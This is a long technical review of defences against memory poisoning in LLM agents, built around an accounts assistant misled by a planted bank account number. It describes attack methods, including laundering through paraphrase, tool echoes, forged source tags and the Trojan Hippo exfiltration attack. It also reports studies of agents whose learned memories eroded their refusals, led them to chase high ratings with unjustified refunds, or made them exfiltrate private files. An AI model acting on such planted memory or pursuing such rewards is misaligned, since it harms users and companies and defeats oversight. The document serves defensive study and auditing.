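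The first theorem is that, in Louck's model, an attacker can get past any gate that relies on an item's content or on lineage links that laundering can change. The attacker plants an item, has the agent paraphrase it and waits for the agent to act on it. The second theorem is that removing write-time origin binding makes the system insecure. The third is that origin binding is sufficient when combined with elevation by two independent trusted sources or approval of the specific action.

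A program called a model checker verified these results by exploring every possible sequence of events in a small model of an agent. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and required two trusted sources for elevation. For the third theorem, the checker found no violation in any of the 3,270 states the model could reach.

Real agents have far more than three memories, so Louck extended the third result. The checker started from every state in the model that met a set of safety conditions, including states the agent could never reach, and confirmed that no single step from them breaks those conditions. Louck then argued by hand that the result doesn't depend on the number of memories or sessions. For example, paraphrasing changes only an item's text and lineage links, and the gate never reads either. The argument is reasonable, but no machine has checked a proof that covers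 systems of every size.

All three results also depend on what the model lets the attacker change. Laundering can alter lineage links but not origin labels, so a gate based on links unsurprisingly fails and one based on origins succeeds. A real agent's monitor would still have to determine that a summary came from an untrusted page.

### How TMA-NM performed

Louck tested five types of defence on eight models from six companies, in settings such as finance, payroll and healthcare. The table below shows the combined results. "Confirmed actions" are legitimate actions with enough trusted support, and "unconfirmed actions" are legitimate actions that relied on an untrusted source.

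| Defence | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions allowed | Unconfirmed actions run without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score | 68% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 47% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session labels | 68% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts at the direct attack and at each of the three forms of laundering. It also allowed every confirmed action, so it did not stop the attacks by refusing everything. Louck describes this as full utility, but that leaves out the work of approving the unconfirmed actions in the last column, since a person would have to approve each one.

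In a larger test that varied the wording of the attacks, they succeeded 31.2% of the time with no defence and in none of 4,032 attempts with TMA-NM. An attacker who knew how the defence worked added false claims such as "[Finance-verified]" to some of them. These claims had no effect on TMA-NM because it ignores any text in an item about that item's source.

Louck then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

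| Version | Openly harmful attacks | Disguised attacks | Attacks by someone who knew the defence | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Full TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Without origin binding | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Without elevation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Without the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Origin binding provides the protection, and elevation allows useful actions that the gate would otherwise block. Louck calls inherited distrust the keystone of the design but did not test the system without it.

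In a more realistic test, agents looked up information over several turns before paying someone or sending data. Undefended agents acted on the poisoned value in 61.7% of 128 runs, and agents with TMA-NM never did. Louck also connected the monitor to Mem0, a memory system used in real products, which extracts facts and rewrites stored text. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it, and the agents completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way. The labels survived Mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept them in a separate record.

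### How much the benchmark shows

Louck built the defence, the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences. The "single-session labels" entry stands in for CaMeL and FIDES, which Louck did not run. It treats everything in long-term memory as clean and allows any action based on a stored item, so its results match those of the undefended agent by design. Xu and colleagues did not run CaMeL or FIDES either, and neither paper compares PPMF with TMA-NM.

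The evidence may also be weaker than the number of runs implies. In 19 of the 32 combinations of model and attack, the attack succeeded exactly 67% of the time against the undefended agent. This suggests a handful of scenarios largely determined the results. If so, repeating them gives less information than 192 separate attacks would, and the stated upper limit of 2% on TMA-NM's true failure rate is probably too low.

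More importantly, the main benchmark treats the hardest part of the problem as solved by giving TMA-NM the correct origin of every laundered item. The benchmark's lineage defence, by contrast, has to work with links that the laundering has already broken. The comparison therefore shows the value of a reliable label but not how to produce one.

### The best reply for lineage

Lineage systems can avoid relying on links that an attacker can break. MemLineage's simplest setting records everything the agent has just read as a parent of the new note, so the link survives however much the model rewords the text. This setting blocked the summarising attack in Ouyang and Hou's tests.

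TMA-NM needs much the same information. To carry a web page's untrusted status over to a note, the monitor needs a record that the agent had read the page. Louck's rule is therefore a form of lineage, except that no later estimate or missing link can make the note trusted.

Louck tested a stricter lineage defence that refuses an action when an item's history is unclear. This reduced the success of attacks that used summaries from 78% to zero, but tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time. The defence also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear. A lineage system could prevent echoes by recording the inputs to each tool call as parents of the output. Louck replies that a lineage system with labels tied to origin would be an example of TMA-NM rather than a rival. This makes the claim that lineage fails hard to dispute, because any lineage system that closes the gap is counted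 as TMA-NM instead.

Louck's tests were also unfair to the lineage defence in at least one case. An attack called Trojan Hippo plants an instruction to send private data to an outsider, and it succeeded 78.5% of the time both with the lineage defence and with no defence. He explains that the outsider's address did not conflict with anything in a trusted registry. But MemLineage refuses a sensitive action if the item behind it descends from an outside source, whether or not there is a conflict. It should therefore have stopped this attack as long as it had recorded the link to that source.

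Lineage can also help the agent complete more work. MemLineage lets a developer specify which sources may authorise each part of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. Ouyang and Hou tested it on 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material, covering payments, emails, file access and messages to other software. A gate that distrusted the whole context allowed none of them. MemLineage completed nine, in some cases by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted source, and it blocked the attacker's value in all 13. These were small scripted tests, but they support checking each value separately instead of rejecting every action the agent takes after it reads a web page.

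### What influenced the note?

Like any lineage system, the monitor can identify what was in the context window when the assistant wrote a note, but not which parts the model used. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels through a language model an open challenge.

The monitor could look for matching text, as Louck did in the larger test of attack wordings. This works if an account number on a web page reappears unchanged in a payment. Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this check by disguising the value. The attacker might write half the number in words and put the other half in a different paragraph, leaving the model to combine them.

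The choice of action can be just as hard to trace. Suppose the assistant reads on a web page that an invoice is overdue, and pays it early to the correct account. The account number came from the supplier database, so a gate that checks only that number would allow the payment, even though the web page influenced its timing.

The cautious solution is to label everything the assistant writes after reading an untrusted page as untrusted. But those labels can spread quickly. Suppose 10% of stored notes are untrusted and the assistant retrieves 15 for each request. If it selects notes independently of their labels, the chance that at least one is untrusted is

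1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

About four in five new notes would then become untrusted, and each would make later notes more likely to be untrusted. Retrieving five notes instead of 15 would reduce the initial share to 41%, but it would still grow as notes accumulated.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this problem, known as label creep. The agents permanently kept every restrictive label they encountered. Most experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, shared among five or more agents. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

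Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer agents had to pass on material they did not need. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but in well-connected systems the number of links to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents reduced the spread in every arrangement the researchers tried. For the accounts assistant, a company could have one agent read the web and another prepare payments.

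No arrangement prevented the problem completely, even one that let every agent send results straight to the agents that needed them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels. However, they ran no language models and counted every call under a restrictive label as a loss, although a real gate would allow many of those calls.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labelling each memory separately so that a whole session doesn't take on the worst label of any memory in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling web text by the site it came from, and using graded labels that estimate how much each source contributed to an output. These approaches should limit how far a bad label spreads, but they still depend on knowing what influenced the model. Graded labels would also have the same weakness as MemLineage's scoring model, since underestimating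 a source's influence could restore authority to an attacker's claim.

A company can avoid some of the problem by storing important statements verbatim. If the finance director says that a supplier requires payment within ten days, the software can save those words with a user label before the model rewrites them. The assistant's summary of the conversation might be untrusted because the assistant also read a web page, but the original statement would keep its authority.

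An agent can remain useful even if most of its own notes are untrusted. The accounts assistant can use them to answer questions and find relevant invoices, then get the account number from the supplier database before it pays. The restrictions would interfere much more with an assistant that books travel based on preferences it has inferred over several months, because there may be no trusted database to check those preferences against.

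### How many sources should agree

The threshold of two trusted sources can be raised, which makes forgery harder but requires the user to approve more actions. Louck tested thresholds from one to four. A legitimate action ran automatically only if it had at least that many trusted confirmations. With a threshold of three, for example, an action with two needed the user's approval.

Louck also tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the confirming sources. With a threshold of two, one compromised source was not enough for the attack to succeed, but two independent ones let it succeed 67% of the time. Raising the threshold to three reduced this to zero. When the two compromised sources shared an administrative domain, a simple count of sources again let through 67% of attacks, while TMA-NM let through none because it counted the pair as one source.

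The monitor can apply this rule only to connections it knows about. A supplier register and a procurement system may run on separate servers and belong to different departments, but a clerk could have updated both from the same fraudulent email. To count them as independent, the company would have to know the provenance of the account number in each.

Louck recommends requiring two independent sources for routine actions that the company can reverse, more for large payments and changes to permissions, and the user's direct approval for the riskiest actions. This seems sensible, but Louck did not measure how often real companies have two independent sources for a routine decision. There may be no independent sources for a new supplier's account number, and a false number is hardest to spot when the supplier is new.

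### Whether people read approval requests

When trusted sources cannot settle the matter, both systems ask a person. PPMF can store an approval and use it again for the same target, so an employee might approve a supplier's account once and then pay it every month. TMA-NM uses each approval only once. PPMF's method should produce fewer requests, but a mistaken approval would continue to authorise payments. Xu and colleagues suggest limiting approvals by date or amount, although the approvals in their tests had no such limits.

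In tests of PPMF's effect on ordinary work, 200 actions with enough support ran without further confirmation, and 50 that lacked support each needed one confirmation. These tests show that the gate triggers no unnecessary requests when its records are complete, but not how many requests an employee would receive in a normal week.

Neither Louck nor Xu and colleagues tested their systems with people making real decisions, so the results also don't show whether the employee would read the approval requests. Xu and colleagues say they did not measure the fatigue that repeated confirmations might cause, and their security claim excludes cases where an attacker tricks a user into approving something. The zeros reported in both papers therefore depend on the assumption that an approval reflects a genuine decision.

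That assumption could matter more than the technical details. If employees approve one in ten fraudulent payments without checking, 10% of the attacks that reach them will succeed, however reliable the gate is. Suppose an employee receives 500 requests and one is fraudulent. An employee who approved them all would be right 499 times, and so would have little reason from experience to look closely at the next request.

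Even a careful reader may not be able to tell that an account number is false. The request would be more useful if it showed the old and new numbers side by side and named the web page that supplied the new one. Ordinary software should write these details, because a model that has read the attacker's text might describe the new number as the supplier's usual account. The employee would still have to call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

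Fewer approval requests would be better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work in which an agent reduces them by taking labels into account while planning, and still completes its tasks. For example, the accounts assistant could look for the supplier's number in a trusted database before considering a note from a web page. The employee would then receive a request only if the database had no number or its number differed from the one in the note.

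A gate also cannot stop a false memory from influencing what the agent tells people. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence, including TMA-NM, which attaches the source to an untrusted answer but doesn't block it. If the accounts assistant tells an employee the new account number, the employee may overlook the source and type the number into the next payment request. The monitor would then label the number as coming from the user and let the payment through.

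## Auditing a memory store and undoing contamination

After an employee types the false account number into a payment request, the accounts assistant may save the number again as something the employee said. The company's filter, ranking and gate would then all accept the bad entry. The harm depends on how many people the entry can reach and whether anyone can find it and undo its effects.

### Separate stores

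The simplest limit is to give each user and each agent a separate store. Some systems keep everyone's entries in one pool and rely on the search software to return the right ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with made-up users in which a pooled search returned other people's entries. Splitting the store, filtering by recorded owner, or checking who owned the results could each prevent this. Splitting seems the safest, because the other two have to work on every search.

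Contamination can spread between separate memory stores through documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants that have private memories and no direct way to communicate. One assistant reads a poisoned file, stores the attacker's text and later reproduces it in a document it writes. A colleague's assistant reads that document and does the same. A company can reduce this risk by labelling each agent-written document with the trust level of its source material.

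Most companies will want assistants to share some notes, so that each employee's assistant doesn't have to learn a supplier's delivery terms separately. A private note should pass a review before it is shared. The reviewer needs to know where the note came from, whether it contains personal data, whom it applies to and when it will go out of date. The note's owner should also approve the exact wording, because an agent that rewrites the note after approval could change its meaning.

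### How shared memory misleads people without an attacker

A note that is correct for one user can produce wrong answers for others. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital employee who asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, a definition the agent then stores. A colleague who means the calendar year later asks the same question and gets the wrong count, with no sign of the error.

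The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, paired each with up to three later tasks and ran every pair three times on GPT-4o. In two hospital databases, the agent reused past questions and the code that had answered them. In a simulated Slack workspace, it could see everyone's earlier conversations. The researchers also tested a cleaning step, in which a model removed personal preferences and local definitions from each interaction before the agent stored it. If the model could not separate these from the useful content, the agent did not store the interaction.

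| Shared memory | Later results affected | Affected after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Yang and colleagues designed each convention to cause an error and chose related tasks that the agent otherwise completed correctly. These rates are therefore closer to the chance of harm when an unsuitable note coincides with a vulnerable request than to how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

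Cleaning worked well on conversations because removing the sentence removed the convention, but in the hospital databases the convention survived in the stored code. A rounding rule may be a single function call that a more thorough cleaner could find, but a person's way of working can shape the whole program. Cleaning reduced the rate for conventions about working methods only from 44% to 41% on one database and from 64% to 50% on the other.

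A company can't rely on complaints to find these errors. On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were confident wrong answers, while on MIMIC-III, 41% of failures produced no answer, which a user would notice. Yang and colleagues suggest tagging each stored item with its user, task and scope, and checking it again before the agent uses it for someone else. They also suggest writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code.

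### PerMIT and community approval

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for users to share memory by building on one another's approvals. One model plans and uses tools but cannot read untrusted memory. A second model reads the memory but has no tools, and it passes the planner a reference to an item instead of the text. The planner can read the item or use it in a sensitive action only after a person or another model approves it at a gate. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

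The researchers prove two properties of this design. Action Integrity means that every value that reaches a sensitive tool matches, character for character, one that the user typed or approved for that tool. The approval doesn't cover purpose, timing or the other details of the action. If an employee approves an account number for the payment tool, the assistant could later use that number in a payment meant for a different supplier. Louck's single-use approvals are stricter but lead to more requests.

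Reasoning Integrity concerns everything else the planner does. Suppose two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, start with the same visible information and have the same user inputs, schedule and random choices, but different untrusted memories. If DT is everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is the planner's behaviour, then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

A false bank note can therefore influence the planner only by changing something displayed at the gate. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the single-user core of both results. Both results assume that source labels are correct, that nobody can alter stored items and that the display is accurate. Anything the user types or approves also counts as trusted, so the results would not protect a company whose employee typed the false number.

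In the shared version, each approval also counts as a signed endorsement of that exact content for that tool. Under the main settings, an entry with ten endorsements from different users becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can rely on it without approving it themselves. A valid rejection freezes this process and sends the entry to a panel of the next 31 eligible users who need it. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and 12 rejections remove it from the shared store.

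Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry becomes community-confirmed in one attempt:

(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − s of k − s honest panellists accept)

Here q is the chance that an honest reviewer spots the poison, N is the number of endorsements needed and f is the number of accounts the attacker controls, of which s can join the panel. The panel has k members, and m of them must accept. With q = 0.6, N = 10, f = 2, s = 1, k = 31 and m = 20, the limit is

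0.4⁸ + P(at least 19 of 30 accept) ≈ 0.07% + 0.83% ≈ 0.9%

Most of the risk comes from the panel, so better reviewers would reduce it, but requiring more endorsements would barely help. However, a reviewer who sees a plausible account number for an unfamiliar supplier may have almost no chance of spotting that it is false. If that chance, q, were 0.1, eight honest reviewers would all miss it 43% of the time. An attacker with ten accounts could supply all the endorsements alone. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.9% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time.

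In five billion simulated attempts, no attack strategy exceeded the calculated limit. But the simulations set the reviewers' accuracy in advance, so they test the arithmetic and the rules, not the reviewers' judgement. Simulated risks were higher when reviewers' errors were correlated, so a panel of people or models that make the same mistakes offers less protection than its size suggests. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the approvals each person had to give by 2.36, or 38%.

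The researchers also tested the single-user system on Trojan Hippo, the attack that plants an instruction to send private data to an outsider. No attacks succeeded when a language model controlled the gate. When the gate approved everything, 0–10% of attacks succeeded, compared with up to 80% for the same models with ordinary memory and no defence. Most of the protection in this test therefore seems to have come from keeping untrusted text away from the planner. The models at the gate also rejected 8–32% of harmless requests, depending on the models used.

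In the final experiment, groups of up to 90 agents built shared knowledge about telecom support tasks without human help. None of 12 planted injections became community-confirmed, but 12 is too few to rule out a failure rate above 20%. With knowledge from 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average completion score on new tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.80, about the same as with an expert-written policy. Kimi-K2.5 also improved, while GLM-5, which already scored 0.96, hardly changed. In each group, the same model family explored the tasks and reviewed the entries, the setup where correlated errors are most likely.

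### What an auditor needs to know

Even a careful review will let some bad entries through. An auditor investigating one has to answer four questions, each requiring a different record.

| Question | Record needed | Answer for the false bank note |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The writer, the channel and the original source | The assistant, from a web page |
| What came from it? | Links from each item to the items made from it | A supplier profile and a weekly summary |
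| Which actions used it? | The items retrieved for each action, the values passed to tools and the gate's decision | One payment |
| What did the store hold on a given date? | Every addition, edit and deletion, with its time | The note, but not yet the profile |

The links between items come from the lineage records that the assistant's software made when it wrote the items. The record of actions needs to show whether the software retrieved the note without the model using it, the model relied on the note without copying any text, or the model copied text from it. If the note's account number appears in the payment, the connection is much stronger.

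Old conversations are not enough to reconstruct the store. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned tool results across sessions, describes each update as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the record of that session, and U is whatever the system does to extract, link or merge information. If U includes a language model, running it again may give a different result. The company should therefore record the changes themselves. It can save a full copy of the store each month and apply the later changes to recover the contents on any date.

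The records also need protection from tampering, which few agent systems seem to have. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed.

### Hash chains and Merkle logs

A tamper-evident log is an append-only record in which an auditor can detect any later change. Suppose the accounts assistant's log has four entries:

- E₁: The assistant saves the bank note from a web page.
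- E₂: It writes a supplier profile from the note.
- E₃: It prepares a payment using the note.
- E₄: An employee approves the payment.

A hash chain includes the previous hash in each new one. If h is the hash function, then

H₁ = h(E₁)
H₂ = h(H₁, E₂)
H₃ = h(H₂, E₃)
H₄ = h(H₃, E₄)

Suppose someone later changes the source in E₁ from "web page" to "finance director". H₁ and every hash after it would change. An auditor who had kept a copy of the original H₄ would see that it no longer matched the log. The copy has to be outside the control of the people who run the log, because they could otherwise change E₁, recalculate the whole chain and replace the copy.

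A Merkle log arranges the hashes as a tree. The software first hashes each entry to get L₁ to L₄, then combines them in pairs:

A = h(L₁, L₂)
B = h(L₃, L₄)
root = h(A, B)

To prove that E₃ is in the log, the company gives the auditor E₃, L₄ and A. The auditor calculates L₃ from E₃, combines it with L₄ to get B, and combines A with B to get the root. If the result matches the root that the auditor saved earlier, E₃ was in the log and nobody has altered it. The proof needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries and about 20 for a log of a million. The auditor can also check, without reading every entry, that a newer version of the log extends an older one. Ouyang and Hou use this structure in MemLineage, following a standard for public logs of website security certificates.

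A log, like a signature, detects alteration but does not stop a bad write that the software records properly. It also omits events the software didn't record. If a script changed the memory files directly, as in the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code, an auditor would have to compare the files with the log to notice.

### Finding bad entries

Random sampling can find common problems with little effort. If 1% of a large store's notes are bad, a random sample of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time. If only one note in 10,000 is bad, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it. An auditor looking for rare but serious mistakes should check all the notes that contain account numbers or standing instructions, and sample the rest. Reading notes individually can still miss an attack. *MemPoison* includes records that look harmless alone but do harm when an agent retrieves them together.

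Software can also look for contradictions, such as a note and a supplier register that give different account numbers. This would probably have caught the false bank details before the payment, but it would not help with a new supplier or a false number that had reached both places. Deleting one side of a contradiction can also be a mistake, since two employees can define "last year" differently and both be right.

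An auditor can test the safeguards by planting a known false item, such as an unusable account number on a test web page. The auditor could have a copy of the assistant read the page, then compare the store before and after each session to see whether the assistant saved the number, labelled it correctly or copied it into other notes. The test should use a copy of the store and simulated payments, because the audit could otherwise contaminate the real system.

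An auditor can also replay a past task with one memory removed. If the assistant pays the false account when the note is present and the correct one when it is absent, the note probably caused the false payment. Yang and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure contamination between users. The auditor has to replay each version several times because a model's answers can vary. Testing each of 15 retrieved memories this way, with five runs of each version, including the original, would take 80 runs.

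Removing memories one at a time also fails when several support the same false claim. Deleting one of three matching notes might change nothing, so each would seem harmless. The auditor can instead remove all the notes from one source together. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to estimate, while the agent is working, how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, so that detection doesn't depend on the memory looking suspicious.

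Offline tracers such as NeuroTaint use the logs of completed sessions to work out how untrusted information moved through an agent. They can use slower analysis than a check that must finish before a payment goes out, but they find the problem only afterwards. Wang and colleagues list NeuroTaint among the unrefereed preprints in their review, and they advise more caution about findings in its field than about better-established work on linking claims to sources.

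The order of events can sometimes reveal an attack. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) examines agents that use a logged memory tool to look up where to send information. Successful attacks required the agent to recall a stored fact before it sent an email, and an auditor can search for that sequence without reading any messages. The search would be less useful for the accounts assistant, which has good reason to look up stored details before every payment. The sequence would not appear in systems that load memory automatically.

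Logs can also expose faults in a defence. Jiang and colleagues investigated why four attacks had succeeded against a policy that was supposed to block outgoing email after an agent read untrusted material. In each case, the email search tool had marked the session as untrusted in one part of the software, but the policy's gate checked another part, where the session was still listed as trusted. The logs established that the gate had failed, but not that a poisoned memory had caused the agent to send the emails.

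### Why step-by-step checks miss slow drift

An audit that examines only the latest change can miss a gradual attack. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied this by simulating 2,614 attack sequences. According to the researcher's article in The Conversation, republished by Stuff, they tested four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They followed the agent's behaviour over time rather than recording only whether each attack succeeded.

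Single-step tests could miss the slow-drift and backdoor attacks. In some sequences, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less worrying, before the attack took effect. A security team that closed its investigation when the agent seemed to have recovered would have stopped too early. The article supports testing whole sequences, but it gives no detection rates, so we can't tell from it how much that would improve detection.

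Suppose a stored rule lets the accounts assistant pay invoices below £1,000 without a second approval, and an attacker gets the limit raised by 5% in each of 20 sessions. The limit would reach about £2,650, but a check that flags any single increase above 10% would never be triggered. An auditor can catch this by comparing the current rule with the last version a responsible person approved, as well as with the previous session's version.

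*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a similar change caused by ordinary conversations, which can gradually distort an agent's stored state and affect its later security decisions. Its proposed defence, StateGuard, checks changes when the agent is about to save them and reverses the dangerous ones. The researchers report that it dealt with the problem on four models with little added computation. Any such check still needs a fixed reference for comparison if each change is small enough to seem reasonable.

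### Recovering from the false bank details

Suppose the company discovers the false account number 30 days after the assistant saved it, when the supplier calls about an unpaid invoice. The company should first stop any pending payments to that account and quarantine the note, so that the assistant can no longer retrieve it but investigators can still read it. Deleting the note immediately would destroy evidence and might make anything derived from it harder to find.

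Next, the auditor follows the lineage from the note to everything made from it, directly or indirectly. The auditor should also check other notes from the same web page and session. Some copies will have no recorded link to the note. For example, an employee may have typed the account number in a message after the assistant mentioned it. The auditor can find these copies by searching for the number.

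| Item found | What the company does with it |
|---|---|
| Supplier profile containing the false number and genuine delivery terms | Rebuilds it from the sources that remain trusted |
| Weekly summary reporting that the supplier changed banks | Writes it again from the week's other notes |
| Employee's message containing the number | Corrects its label and quarantines any memory made from it |
| Saved procedure that looks up bank details online | Suspends it until an engineer has reviewed it |

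Rebuilding an item from its sources is safer than editing out the false sentence. In the hospital experiments, a convention could survive in code after a model had removed it from the accompanying text, and a false claim might survive in a summary's conclusions in the same way. If the company no longer has the sources, it should delete the item. It also needs to update the search index and any copies that other agents hold. If the developer has trained a model on the note, none of this will remove what the model learned.

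Repairing the memory does not recover the money, so the company should also ask its bank to recall the payment and confirm the correct details through a phone number it already has. It should review every action that used the note or anything derived from it, including answers to employees, who may have acted on the number in the note outside the system. It should also find out how the note got in, because the assistant may save the same number again if it rereads the page under the same rules.

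As a final check, the auditor can replay the original payment request in a simulated system. The assistant should now choose the correct account or ask for help. Few researchers have measured how well a full recovery like this works, and Wang and colleagues list recovery tests among the field's open problems.

### Restoring an earlier copy

The company could instead restore a snapshot of the whole store from the day before the assistant saved the note. This is faster and doesn't depend on complete lineage. But if the assistant writes 40 notes a day, the company would lose about 1,200 notes to remove perhaps four or five bad ones. Some of the lost notes might be corrections, and without them other errors would return.

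Restoring a snapshot is more attractive when an attacker has altered many files directly or when the lineage records are missing. The company still has to know when the contamination began, because a dormant memory could have been in the store for months, and every recent snapshot would then contain it. The company also needs a hash recorded when the snapshot was taken, to check that nobody has altered it since.

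Combining the two methods would often work better. The company could restore the last clean snapshot, then add back later notes whose sources it has checked. It could start with statements that employees typed and records from the supplier database, and leave notes from web pages until someone needs them. Like the slower method, this would repair only the store, so the company would still have to review the payments and answers that came from the bad note.

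### Deleting personal data

Snapshots and permanent logs conflict with a person's request to delete their data. Suppose an employee asks the company to remove a note about a medical appointment. If the log contains the full note, the company can't honor the request without breaking the log's hashes. Restoring an old snapshot could also bring the note back months after the company deleted it.

A partial remedy is to keep only a hash of each entry in the log and store the entry itself where the company can delete it. When the company deletes an entry, it adds a deletion marker, often called a tombstone, to the log. An auditor can still verify the rest of the log and see that the entry once existed, but can no longer read it. After restoring a snapshot, the software can use the tombstones to delete the same entries again. MemLineage's log uses both hashes and tombstones.

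A hash can still reveal short or predictable information. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so a computer could hash them all and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company deletes the value along with the text. Who wrote the note and when may also be sensitive, so the log should keep only as much of that information as an auditor needs.

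Deletion also has to follow the lineage, because the medical appointment may appear in a summary or a user profile. It also creates a security risk, since an attacker or a dishonest employee could request the deletion of a note to hide what it said. The tombstone should therefore record who authorised the deletion and why, without repeating the deleted information. If the note is part of an active investigation, the company may want to quarantine it for a limited time before deleting it, where the law allows.

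## Lessons and skills that agents write from experience

The accounts assistant's procedure for looking up bank details online is harder to deal with than the false note, because the procedure contains no false statement and nobody planted it. The assistant wrote it after a task that seemed to go well.

### From a finished task to a lesson

An agent that learns from experience starts with the record of a finished task, including the request, the tool calls and the outcome. A model reads the record and extracts something reusable, which might be a reflection on what went wrong, a rule such as "check the currency before paying", or a piece of code. Software then adds the new item to a library, merges it with a similar one or discards it. ExpeL, a research agent, stores reflections, while Voyager, which learned to play Minecraft, stores code.

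Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, write this update as

Lₜ₊₁ = E(Lₜ, Qₜ, Tₜ)

where Lₜ is the current skill library, Qₜ is a batch of tasks, Tₜ is the record of how the agent did them, and E is the learning method. Nothing in the formula requires the new library to be safe. Learning methods mostly keep what worked, and Chen and colleagues point out that success shows an update is useful but doesn't give the agent permission to apply it more widely.

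Suppose an employee in a hurry asks the assistant to pay a regular supplier before the second approval arrives. The payment goes through, and the assistant saves the rule "Pay urgent invoices first and collect the approval afterwards." The provenance record correctly names the assistant as the author, the signature is valid, and the lineage includes only an employee and the company's own systems. The rule is still unsafe because the assistant turned the employee's exception for one payment into a policy.

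### How ordinary work can make an agent less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they learn, even without an attacker. They studied changes to memory, tools, workflows and the model's weights.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context window. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

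This is a large change for an agent that had only been fixing bugs, but the result comes from one model. The comparison was also with an agent that had no memory, so it doesn't show whether the lessons themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long block of coding advice would have done the same.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models a written history of past actions and the feedback each action had received. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models made an unsafe choice in 71.8% of cases, doing what had earned good feedback against the interests of the user or the company. Without the history, they made no unsafe choices. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the experiment measures how readily models follow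 a misleading record, not how often such a record arises.

They also let a simulated customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. An auditor checking that memory for false entries would have found none, because the customer did get the refund and give the rating.

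Agents also wrote unsafe tools. In each of 25 tests, an agent did a harmless task for which it could write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. It then got a similar task in which a careless tool could do damage, such as unpacking an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the researchers judged the outcome of the second task unsafe 65.5% of the time. (The figure in the paper's introduction is over 76%, but 76% was the result for the worst model.) In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself was faulty. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

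A workflow that improves an agent's work can also make the agent less safe. After software optimised a workflow for ordinary coding problems, the share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, and it tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

### The gates between an unsafe skill and harm

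Shao and colleagues' agents learned from harmless work and then complied with more harmful requests. Mao and colleagues tested the reverse, in which an agent learns from harmful tasks and then does harm during harmless ones. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks the agent to add the standard scripts to a fresh copy of the code. The agent follows its saved skill and sends the private settings to the outside address.

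This can happen only if the agent writes the unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill for a later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks to observe each step. Every sequence alternated nine malicious tasks with nine related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over from one task to the next, so any lasting change had to come through it.

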